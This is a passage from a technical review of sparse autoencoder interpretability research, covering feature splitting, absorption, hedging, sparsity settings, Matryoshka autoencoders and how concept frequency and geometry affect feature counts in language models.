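If the latents in large dictionaries combine simpler features, it should be possible to separate them. To do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the network's activations. The meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, and used about four of them on average to reconstruct each direction.

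The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby involved sports, words that start with R, and Ireland. The latent for the Android operating system involved mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

As a check, Leask and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to pick a latent's description from a list of five, given descriptions of that latent's meta-latents. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

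"Einstein" takes one latent in the large dictionary but six meta-latents. The count of six also depends on the size and sparsity researchers choose for the meta-autoencoder, so it shouldn't be treated as the true count. If they allowed eight active meta-latents on average instead of four, the average latent would look twice as complex.

The decomposition also explains only 55% of the variance in the latent directions. Shi and colleagues note that it reconstructs directions but doesn't test when latents are active or what changing them does. The direction for Einstein could lie close to the direction for scientists because the two have similar effects on the next word, even if the network doesn't build one from the other.

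Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to provide such a set and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. If they are right, a feature count has no meaning without a dictionary size, and the simplicity argument gives no reason to prefer one size to another.

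### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the strongest reply. They argue that dictionaries of different sizes can differ as much as they do even if the network has one fixed set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that the network represents every input x exactly as

f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are the directions of M atoms. The list z(x) gives the atoms' strengths on input x, which are never negative, and at most K are above zero. A must also satisfy ||Av|| ≥ γ||v|| for some constant γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, so that two different combinations of at most K atoms can't produce the same vector.

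Now suppose that another dictionary describes the same representations exactly, using m latents with at most k active at once, and that it keeps sparse combinations distinguishable in the same way. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the data are rich enough, it must be the atomic dictionary with its entries in a different order whenever any one of these conditions holds:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K
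- m < M and k < 2K

Therefore, no other dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total must use at least 2K at once for some inputs.

The data are rich enough if every set of K atoms occurs together with strengths that vary freely, meaning that the strengths for each set do not all fit inside a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. The colored shapes don't meet this condition. They have M = 6 and K = 2, yet the nine-latent dictionary describes them with k = 1, which would be impossible if the data were rich enough. Only nine of the 15 possible pairs of features occur, because nothing is both blue and green or both a circle and a square. The strengths don't vary either. If "blue" could be strong while "square" was weak, and the reverse, a single latent could not reproduce both cases because its direction is fixed.

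Real data probably fail the condition too, at least for some concepts, since a word can't start with both S and T. Real autoencoders also reconstruct imperfectly and, on this theory, usually have fewer latents than the network has atoms. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a further result, the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents has one that closely matches atom i whenever

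pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on how close the match must be, but not on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

This result requires that exactly K atoms are active on each input, that for any two atoms, each sometimes appears without the other, and that strengths vary over their full range. The dictionary must also allow K active latents and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Not every combination of atoms has to occur, so the result can still apply when colors exclude each other. The principle covers only dictionaries with fewer latents than the network has atoms, which excludes the case of nine latents for six features.

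Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. In a very small vocabulary, "sidewalktree" would be a useful word. But describing a tree on its own would take another word meaning "without the sidewalk", and two separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would then work better. Similarly, a latent that combines concepts is efficient only when those concepts rarely occur separately.

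The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms sure to be recovered grows as the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 32 times larger guarantees fewer than six times as many. In simulations with known atoms, however, autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

### Why a broad latent might return

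Feature splitting seems to contradict the recovery principle, because a common atom should not disappear as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues explain this with three atoms, for pets, cats and dogs, where the pet atom is active whenever either of the others is. The latents that an autoencoder learns depend on how many it can spare for this family:

| Latents available | What they represent | Count for "pet" | Count for "cat" | Latents active on a cat |
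|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Pets, with a little of cats and dogs | 1 | No latent separates cats from dogs | 1 |
| 2 | Pets plus cats; pets plus dogs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Pets; cats; dogs | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count for "pet" rises from one to two and then returns to one. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for families like this, in which a parent atom always appears with exactly one of its two children. Each family needs three latents, so the condition becomes pᵢ ≥ C · T(⌊m/3⌋), where pᵢ is the parent's frequency and T now sums over families.

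This version guarantees when latents are active, but not their directions. The cat latent's direction can shift away from the pet direction without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents, as long as the pet latent becomes stronger on cats to compensate. So when one concept implies another, a count based on when latents are active is safer than one based on their directions.

### Tests on two embedding models

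Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that a computer can compare texts. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on vectors for about 90 million texts, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. They allowed 32 active latents in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest.

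If the theory is right, many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. With a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match, the shares were:

| Dictionary size | Gemini latents matched in every larger dictionary | Nemotron latents matched in every larger dictionary |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The result for the dictionary with 4,096 latents is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries simply divide everything more finely. Common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. But fewer than half of the latents in the 32,768-latent dictionary persisted, even though they needed matches in only two larger dictionaries, compared with five for those in the 4,096-latent dictionary.

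The cutoff is also too loose to rule out splitting. In the pet example, the broad latent has a similarity of 0.87 with the latent for "pets plus cats", so it would count as persisting even though it had split. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation between their activity, which gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron at 4,096 latents. This is better evidence, but if half of all pets were cats and pets were rare, the latents for pets and cats would have a correlation of about 0.7, right at the cutoff.

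The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms common in both. When Peng and colleagues varied the training texts, dictionaries of 16,384 latents shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so the dictionaries' overlap doesn't come only from similarity between the texts.

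One experiment tested whether broad and narrow latents can coexist, using categories with a known hierarchy: first letters and two-letter beginnings of words, continents and countries, and the levels of biological classification. For each category, the latent that recognized it best was chosen, and its F1 was measured on new examples. Average F1 was highest in the two largest dictionaries at every level, from the broadest categories to the narrowest.

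Words that start with "a" show the predicted loss and return. The table gives the share of words with three different beginnings on which Gemini's best "starts with a" latent was active:

| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the 2,048-latent dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the words that the general latent missed. Their directions included part of the general "a" direction, as expected from the pet example. A probe for "starts with a" could therefore use one latent in the smallest dictionary, would need several in the middle one, and could again use one in the largest.

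The decline disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit of 128 active latents as the largest. They infer that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. In the pet example, separate latents for pets and cats require two active latents on every cat, so an autoencoder limited to one will combine them however large its dictionary is. The apparent effect of dictionary size may therefore be due to sparsity.

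### What stable atoms would leave open

If the atomic theory is correct, the number of atoms in a concept is a fact about the network. Counts would vary because some dictionaries are too small or too sparse, and researchers could repeat a count with larger and larger dictionaries until it stopped changing. They would need to test a wide range of sizes, since two medium-sized dictionaries might both give "pet" a count of two.

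If a concept's latents are counted by label, the count can keep growing with dictionary size even if the original latent never splits. For example, every dictionary might have a latent for "blue", while larger ones add latents for navy, sky blue and the blue of a political party.

Studies differ in which latents they treat as basic. Leask and colleagues break latents from a large dictionary into parts that resemble the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, approximating a latent for "transform" in the 4,096-latent dictionary as a combination of 17 latents from the largest dictionary, including ones for the Transformers films, electrical transformers and change in general. A direction can often be written as a sum in more than one way, so a successful decomposition doesn't show which units the network uses.

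Better evidence comes from the similarity between related latents. If latents for different two-letter beginnings all contain the general "a" direction, they should be similar to one another, and become less so once a separate latent represents that direction. In Gemini, the median similarity among latents for words starting with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. This fits the atomic theory, but the result covers only spelling in one model.

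It is also unclear whether the results carry over to chat models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B. For the outputs of its attention layers, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently than the smaller ones at the same L0. He and colleagues suggest that splitting may be responsible, but they did not test this.

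### The strong feature hypothesis

Using latents to measure the complexity of any concept also relies on something close to the strong feature hypothesis, which is that a network represents everything it uses as directions, each standing for one thing people can understand. A long enough list of features would then describe the network completely. The weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions has much better support.

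The equation f(x) = Az(x) assumes that directions account for the whole representation. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist, and that one could even take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption. Results on larger dictionaries give some grounds for doubt. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, in which the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary with m latents is

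0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 25% for 131,072, and it never falls below 18.6%. The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation and may reflect poor training, so it doesn't refute the equation. But it is no evidence that a larger dictionary would eventually account for everything.

Even a unique set of atoms might not match human concepts. An atom might track an intermediate step in a calculation, such as how many times the network has repeated an operation, and mean little to someone reading only the text. It is also unclear which human concepts are simple. "Dog" seems simpler than "greyhound", but one could also regard "dog" as a combination of all the breeds.

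A system can also behave as if it had a piece of knowledge or a goal without representing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer a move because a search through thousands of positions favored it, without storing the reason in any internal variable. An animal can behave in ways that spread its genes without representing that aim. If a language model pursued a goal through many separate habits, no dictionary of any size would have a latent for the goal, so the goal's feature count would be zero however complex it was.

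## How the sparsity penalty changes the count

A dictionary with one latent for every feature can still give misleading counts. One reason is absorption, as when the "short" latent supplied the "starts with S" direction and the general "starts with S" latent stayed inactive. Absorption makes "starts with S" look more complex, because recognizing every S-word takes several latents. It also makes "short" look simpler, because one fewer latent is active on it.

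### Absorption in a four-feature model

To find out why absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. The features had perpendicular unit directions, and each was either absent or present with strength 1. One occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an L1 autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them perfectly.

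The researchers then made one of the rare features (the child) occur only with the common one (the parent), still on 5% of inputs. The autoencoder again learned the two unrelated features correctly. But the parent's latent was now active only when the parent occurred without the child, and the child's latent added both the parent's and the child's directions.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, no absorption | Active latents, absorption | Total strength, no absorption | Total strength, absorption |
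|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

As with "blue square", a latent whose direction has length 1 must have a strength of √2 to reconstruct two perpendicular features. The L1 cost with absorption is therefore 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.27. Reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, so even a very weak L1 penalty favors it.

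Absorption can also be partial. Let δ be the share of the parent's direction that moves into the child's latent, so that the parent's latent has strength 1 − δ when both features are present. Chanin and colleagues prove that reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, while the expected L1 cost is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Here p₁₁ is the probability that both features occur and p₁₀ the probability that the parent occurs alone. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer than 1, which makes absorption look cheaper than it is. With the length fixed at 1, the cost becomes

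p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀

This also keeps falling until δ = 1, so the conclusion still holds. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only dictionaries in this family, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

In the four-feature model, the parent's latent is active on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent. A probe using only this latent has an F1 of 0.89, and reaches 1 only when the child's latent is added. The count for the parent rises from one to two, although the data still contain one parent feature. If n children each absorb the parent, covering all the inputs that contain it takes 1 + n latents.

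However, a k-sparse probe may not show the increase. If 20 child latents each absorb 1% of the parent's inputs, adding each child to the probe raises F1 by less than 0.01. A rule that counts another latent only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03 then gives a count of one, although it takes 21 latents to cover all the inputs.

Absorption also occurs in less regular data. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary slightly, the parent's latent often stayed weakly active alongside the child's. Its activation was 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another test, the parent was absent from 5% of the child's appearances. The parent's latent then had an activation of 0.67 when both features were present and 1 when the parent was alone. A count of active latents would miss this partial weakening.

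Absorption also occurred without an L1 penalty, in an autoencoder with 12 features and a limit of two active latents per input on average. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15%. Inputs therefore contained 2.14 features on average, slightly over the limit. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit.

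This arithmetic suggests that an L1 penalty always encourages absorption, while a hard limit does so only when it is too tight. That difference would explain why a looser limit stopped the "starts with a" latents in embedding models from losing words.

### Measuring absorption in language models

The "starts with S" latent that missed "short" came from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. It otherwise detected S-words fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

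To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, they:

1. used k-sparse probes to find the main latents for the letter;
2. found the tokens that an ordinary probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents were inactive, sampling 200 if there were more;
3. estimated how much removing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter on those tokens;
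4. counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the ordinary probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose as dictionary size increased and as L0 fell. Shi and colleagues reported that the highest average rates were about 0.35.

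The true absorption rate is probably higher. The procedure misses cases where two or more latents share the absorbed direction, because no single latent stands out, and cases where a main latent is only weakened. It also finds no absorption from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onward, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original token has little effect. Chanin and colleagues suggest a version that adds up how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, which would cover all three cases but needs more thresholds.

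Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the procedure flags absorption where there is none. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, although they expect any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work about as well as 1.0. All these results come from one task, spelling. Spelling is convenient to study because every word has a known first letter, but absorption could be more or less common for concepts such as honesty.

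No single L0 solves the problem for every concept. At low L0, the letter latents were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. A higher L0 reduced the misses but made the latents active on more of the wrong words. The best balance for many letters was at an L0 of about 30 to 50, but for rare letters such as z it was at the lowest L0 tested. A researcher who compares z with S in one dictionary is therefore likely to measure at least one of them at an unsuitable L0.

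### Hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption grows with dictionary size, but small dictionaries have the opposite problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that a dictionary with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features into the latents it has. They call this hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction term of the loss.

Their simplest example has a parent on 25% of inputs, a child on a fifth of those, and only one latent. The ideal latent would represent the parent and ignore the child. If its direction is at an angle θ from the parent's, toward the child's, the expected squared error (ignoring the constant vector) is

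0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0, where the latent represents only the parent, the error is 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when θ is about 13° and the child's share of the direction is 0.24 times the parent's. The trained autoencoder learned nearly this mixture, with a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it doesn't activate the latent on any additional inputs.

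The child now has no latent of its own, so counting latents by label would give it a count of zero. But the mixed latent has a strength of about 0.97 when only the parent is present and 1.20 when the child is present too. In data this clean, a probe could detect either concept from this latent by using a different cutoff for each, so both concepts would have a count of one, based on the same latent.

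Hedging can occur without a strict hierarchy. If the child feature sometimes occurs alone but is more common alongside the parent, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't remove it.

The researchers looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained dictionaries and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should shift as it lost that part. They measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected for 64 random directions. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

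In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to represent style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most represented "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

Hedging is an error only if the network keeps the correlated features separate. Shi and colleagues note that a network can itself merge correlated features. If it merges two of them, a dictionary that does the same describes the network correctly, and the pair should count as one feature.

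### The wrong number of active latents

Features can also mix when the dictionary is large enough but the number of active latents is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on an average input. They then trained autoencoders with 50 latents and different values of L0:

| L0 | What the latents represented |
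|---:|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features, with the most common features worst affected |
| 11 | Each latent matched one feature |
| 18 | Many latents were correct, but others were mixtures |

The mixed dictionary learned at an L0 of 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary limited to five active latents (4.88), so the mixing was not a failure of training. When 11 features are present but only five latents can be active, the error is lower if each latent also represents parts of the features that usually occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can reduce the error, so training moves away from that dictionary even if it starts there.

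The common practice of choosing the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0 would reject the correct dictionary at an L0 of 5.

In a smaller example, five features each occurred on 40% of inputs, and the first was positively correlated with the other four. With L0 at the correct value of 2, each latent matched one feature. With L0 at 1.8, the other four latents also included some of the first feature's direction. Counting latents by direction, with a low enough cutoff, would then raise the first feature's count from one to five.

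In a real network nobody knows the correct L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding it from the dictionary. They average the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of latent directions. Latents that share parts of the same features resemble one another, so the average should be lowest when there is least mixing. In the 50-feature data, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse probes performed best at the L0 chosen this way. By this standard, most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

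The method relies on features being nearly perpendicular. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, the correct dictionary would contain similar latents, and the lowest average might be at the wrong L0. There may also be no single L0 that is correct for every purpose. Shi and colleagues point to artificial data in which the latents' directions were most accurate at one L0 and the timing of their activations was most accurate at another.

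Researchers who tune L0 during training should start high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoder still learned the correct features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. Two dictionaries with the same size and final L0 can therefore give different counts if L0 started high for one and low for the other.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The best-known remedy for absorption changes the training objective. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Their main experiment used five sizes. The smallest dictionary was the first 2,048 latents, the next was the first 6,144, and the largest was all 65,536. Each had to reconstruct the activations on its own, and the loss added up the errors from all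 five.

The four-feature model shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's. If the parent's latent is inactive when both features are present, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the latent is active, the error is 1. Absorption on 5% of inputs therefore adds 0.05 to the smallest dictionary's average error. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't have this added error.

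Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets it vary between inputs. Both autoencoders had an L0 of 40 and used the same layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

With the same network and L0, the average feature count for a first letter fell from three to one, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer.

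That doesn't prove the correct count is one. Shi and colleagues object that the nesting imposes a hierarchy on the latents without showing that the network uses one. Independent evidence supports a count of one for first letters, since a probe can find a single direction for each letter, and removing the S direction from the "short" latent eliminated its effect. No such check exists for most concepts.

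The inner dictionaries are also small, which causes hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two errors would offset each other. In artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, making each inner dictionary's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores. But they also show that a single weight can't always balance the two errors for every family of features.

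Absorption can also be partial. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that if a parent and child latent are both active, the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. Matryoshka training reduces the cases in which the parent is completely inactive, but this weakening persists. The paper suggests that a less sparse autoencoder with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

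Another remedy keeps a single dictionary. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption and splitting to objectives that assess sparsity separately for each input, and adds a term that encourages consistency across inputs. It reports less of both, with no worse reconstruction.

### Predicting when a family shares one latent

Researchers might be able to correct for these distortions if they could predict them. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for a related effect, in which one latent for a whole family, such as fruit, replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. The paper calls this absorption too, but it is almost the reverse of the "starts with S" case, where the general latent loses inputs to specific ones.

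In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length α that is unique to the child. If k children are present, a dictionary of children reconstructs the input perfectly with k active latents. With a penalty of λ per active latent, this costs λk. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent but misses the unique parts, which costs λ + α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when λ is above

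λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.50 when two children are present and about 0.31 when five are. If only one child is present, sharing the parent's latent never lowers the penalty, so the formula doesn't predict merging for words that name one fruit at a time.

The formula matched all 30 artificial settings to within 15%, but this mostly confirms the algebra, because the test compared the same two quantities as the formula. Trained TopK autoencoders, a harder test, switched within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The four failures all had families of 16 children, where the dictionaries kept a parent latent as well as latents for the children's unique parts.

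Zhang and colleagues tested a real network, the small language model Pythia-160m, on families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. They measured how often the same latent was the most active for every word in a family. Their preregistered test required this measure to have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the predicted boundary, but the correlation was +0.41. They attributed this to family size, since one latent is more likely to be the most active for every word by chance when the family is small.

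They then developed a second measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the parent with how well they match the children. They fixed every detail of the measure before testing it on new families. The correlations, adjusted for family size, were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and they didn't appear with random groups of words.

The held-out result is evidence that dictionaries treat families differently in a predictable way, but nobody could yet use the formula to correct a count. The researchers didn't know how many children were active, so they used family size instead. Once they adjust for family size, the predicted boundary depends mainly on how much the children differ, so the test provides little evidence about the k in the formula. The test also covers one model, and the measure differs between the two layers.

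### What the objective favors

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks which dictionaries can be optimal under an L1 penalty, whatever the data. One result is that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, and their directions differ, some small change to the dictionary will lower the loss.

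Splitting and absorption both remove the conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one for each breed. Absorption keeps the "dog" latent but narrows it to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. If the dictionary has no latent for labradors, then under the same theory the "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, which is called hedging.

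The absence of a general dog latent from a dictionary is not evidence that the network has no general dog feature. Even if the network had one, an L1 autoencoder trained to the optimum would have no latent for it once it had latents for all the breeds. This doesn't contradict the return of general latents in large dictionaries for embedding models, because those dictionaries used a hard limit instead of an L1 penalty.

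Dorrell tested an L1 autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so a count can also change with the text used to measure it. The test is fairly lenient, since a pair like "labrador" and "dog" can pass if "labrador" is active without "dog" on just a few inputs. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and they assume an ideal encoder that finds the best strengths for each input.

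Dorrell also shows that with enough latents, the L1 objective has an optimal solution with one latent per data point, much like the structureless dictionary Gao and colleagues described.

### Which way each distortion moves a count

The effect of each distortion depends on whether a researcher counts the latents attributed to a concept or the latents active on an input:

| Distortion | Latents attributed to a concept | Latents active on an input |
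|---|---|---|
| Absorption | More for the general concept, up to 1 + n | Fewer |
| Hedging, or one latent for a family | None for the specific concept, or only a shared one | Fewer |
| L0 too low | More when counting by direction, because correlated concepts share latents | Fewer |
| L0 too high | Could go either way, because some latents are mixtures | More |

The distortions affect different concepts, so no single correction would work for them all. Absorption inflates the counts of general concepts with many common subtypes, while hedging hides concepts too rare to have their own latent. At the same settings, "animal" could have a count of 30 and "wabi-sabi" a count of zero, even if the network used one feature for each.

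## How a concept's frequency and shape change the count

A concept as rare as "wabi-sabi" can have no latent of its own because an autoencoder has a limited number of latents, and training tends to use them where they reduce the loss most. How much a latent reduces the loss depends on how often a feature occurs and on its geometry, the shape its activation vectors trace out.

### Sharing out the latents

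Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. Suppose that feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs, and that an autoencoder with nᵢ latents for it has an average loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) on those inputs. With N latents in total, the best allocation minimizes

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

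The losses can be added this way only if each latent serves a single feature and different features occupy perpendicular parts of activation space. Absorption violates the first assumption, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, because a latent like "short" also supplies part of another feature. Their model therefore describes the effects frequency and geometry would have on their own.

In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with strength 1. If a feature has no latent, the loss on an input that contains it is 1. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty λ, which we can assume is less than 1. A second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss any further. The first latent for feature i therefore lowers the total loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), and the best dictionary has one latent for each of the N most common features.

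In this case a feature's count is one if it is common enough and zero if it isn't. A feature for prime numbers and a feature for the letter S would both have a count of one, even though a prime is harder to recognize.

### Which concepts get a latent

Real dictionaries show a similar cutoff. In 2024, researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for latents for individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Elements that appeared frequently in the training text almost always had a latent, while those that rarely appeared did not.

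The cutoff, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent, was similar in all four categories and fell as dictionaries grew. It was slightly below 1/A, where A is the number of latents that were ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such latents, so its cutoff was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents for an even chance of having one.

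Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The dictionary may have represented the rest through combinations of latents, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

The autoencoders and the network were trained on similar text, so the experiment can't show whether the autoencoders' training data or the network's matters. The rare elements may have appeared too few times for the autoencoders to learn them, or the network itself may represent them only weakly, in which case a count of zero would be partly correct.

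The effect also appears in images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labeled attributes in photographs of birds. None of the four images retrieved for the latent matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with that attribute, which the paper attributes to the small number of such birds in the collection. It also finds that chance matches become more common as dictionaries grow.

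### When a feature can use many latents

Some features vary continuously. A network might represent the time of day as a position on a circle, or temperature as a position along a curve. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. A single latent has a fixed direction, so it can't reproduce a whole circle, but each additional latent may improve the approximation a little.

In their model, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β). When β is small, each additional latent reduces the loss only slightly, but the improvement continues over many latents. They also assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so frequencies drop quickly when α is large.

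At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. One more latent must therefore save the same amount on every feature. The saving on feature i is approximately pᵢβnᵢ^(−(1+β)), and setting it equal across features gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β))

With β = 0.25, the exponent is 0.8, so a feature ten times as common as another of the same shape gets about 6.3 (10^0.8) times as many latents.

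The latents spent on common features are unavailable for rare ones. Let D(N) be the number of features that have at least one latent. If β is greater than α, D(N) grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α,

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83. Making the dictionary ten times larger yields about 6.8 times as many features, and making it a hundred times larger yields about 46 times as many. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature takes up about 18% of the latents.

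Whether α or β is larger determines how far the discovery of new features lags behind dictionary size. The formula for nᵢ holds in either case, so common features get higher counts even when discovery keeps up.

A single continuous feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others needed only one latent each, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

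### Dozens of latents for a circle

The simulation assumes a formula for the loss, so Michaud and colleagues also trained autoencoders on actual shapes. One shape was a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. Autoencoders trained on it with an L1 penalty tiled the circle, meaning they covered it with latents that were each active on a short arc. The loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

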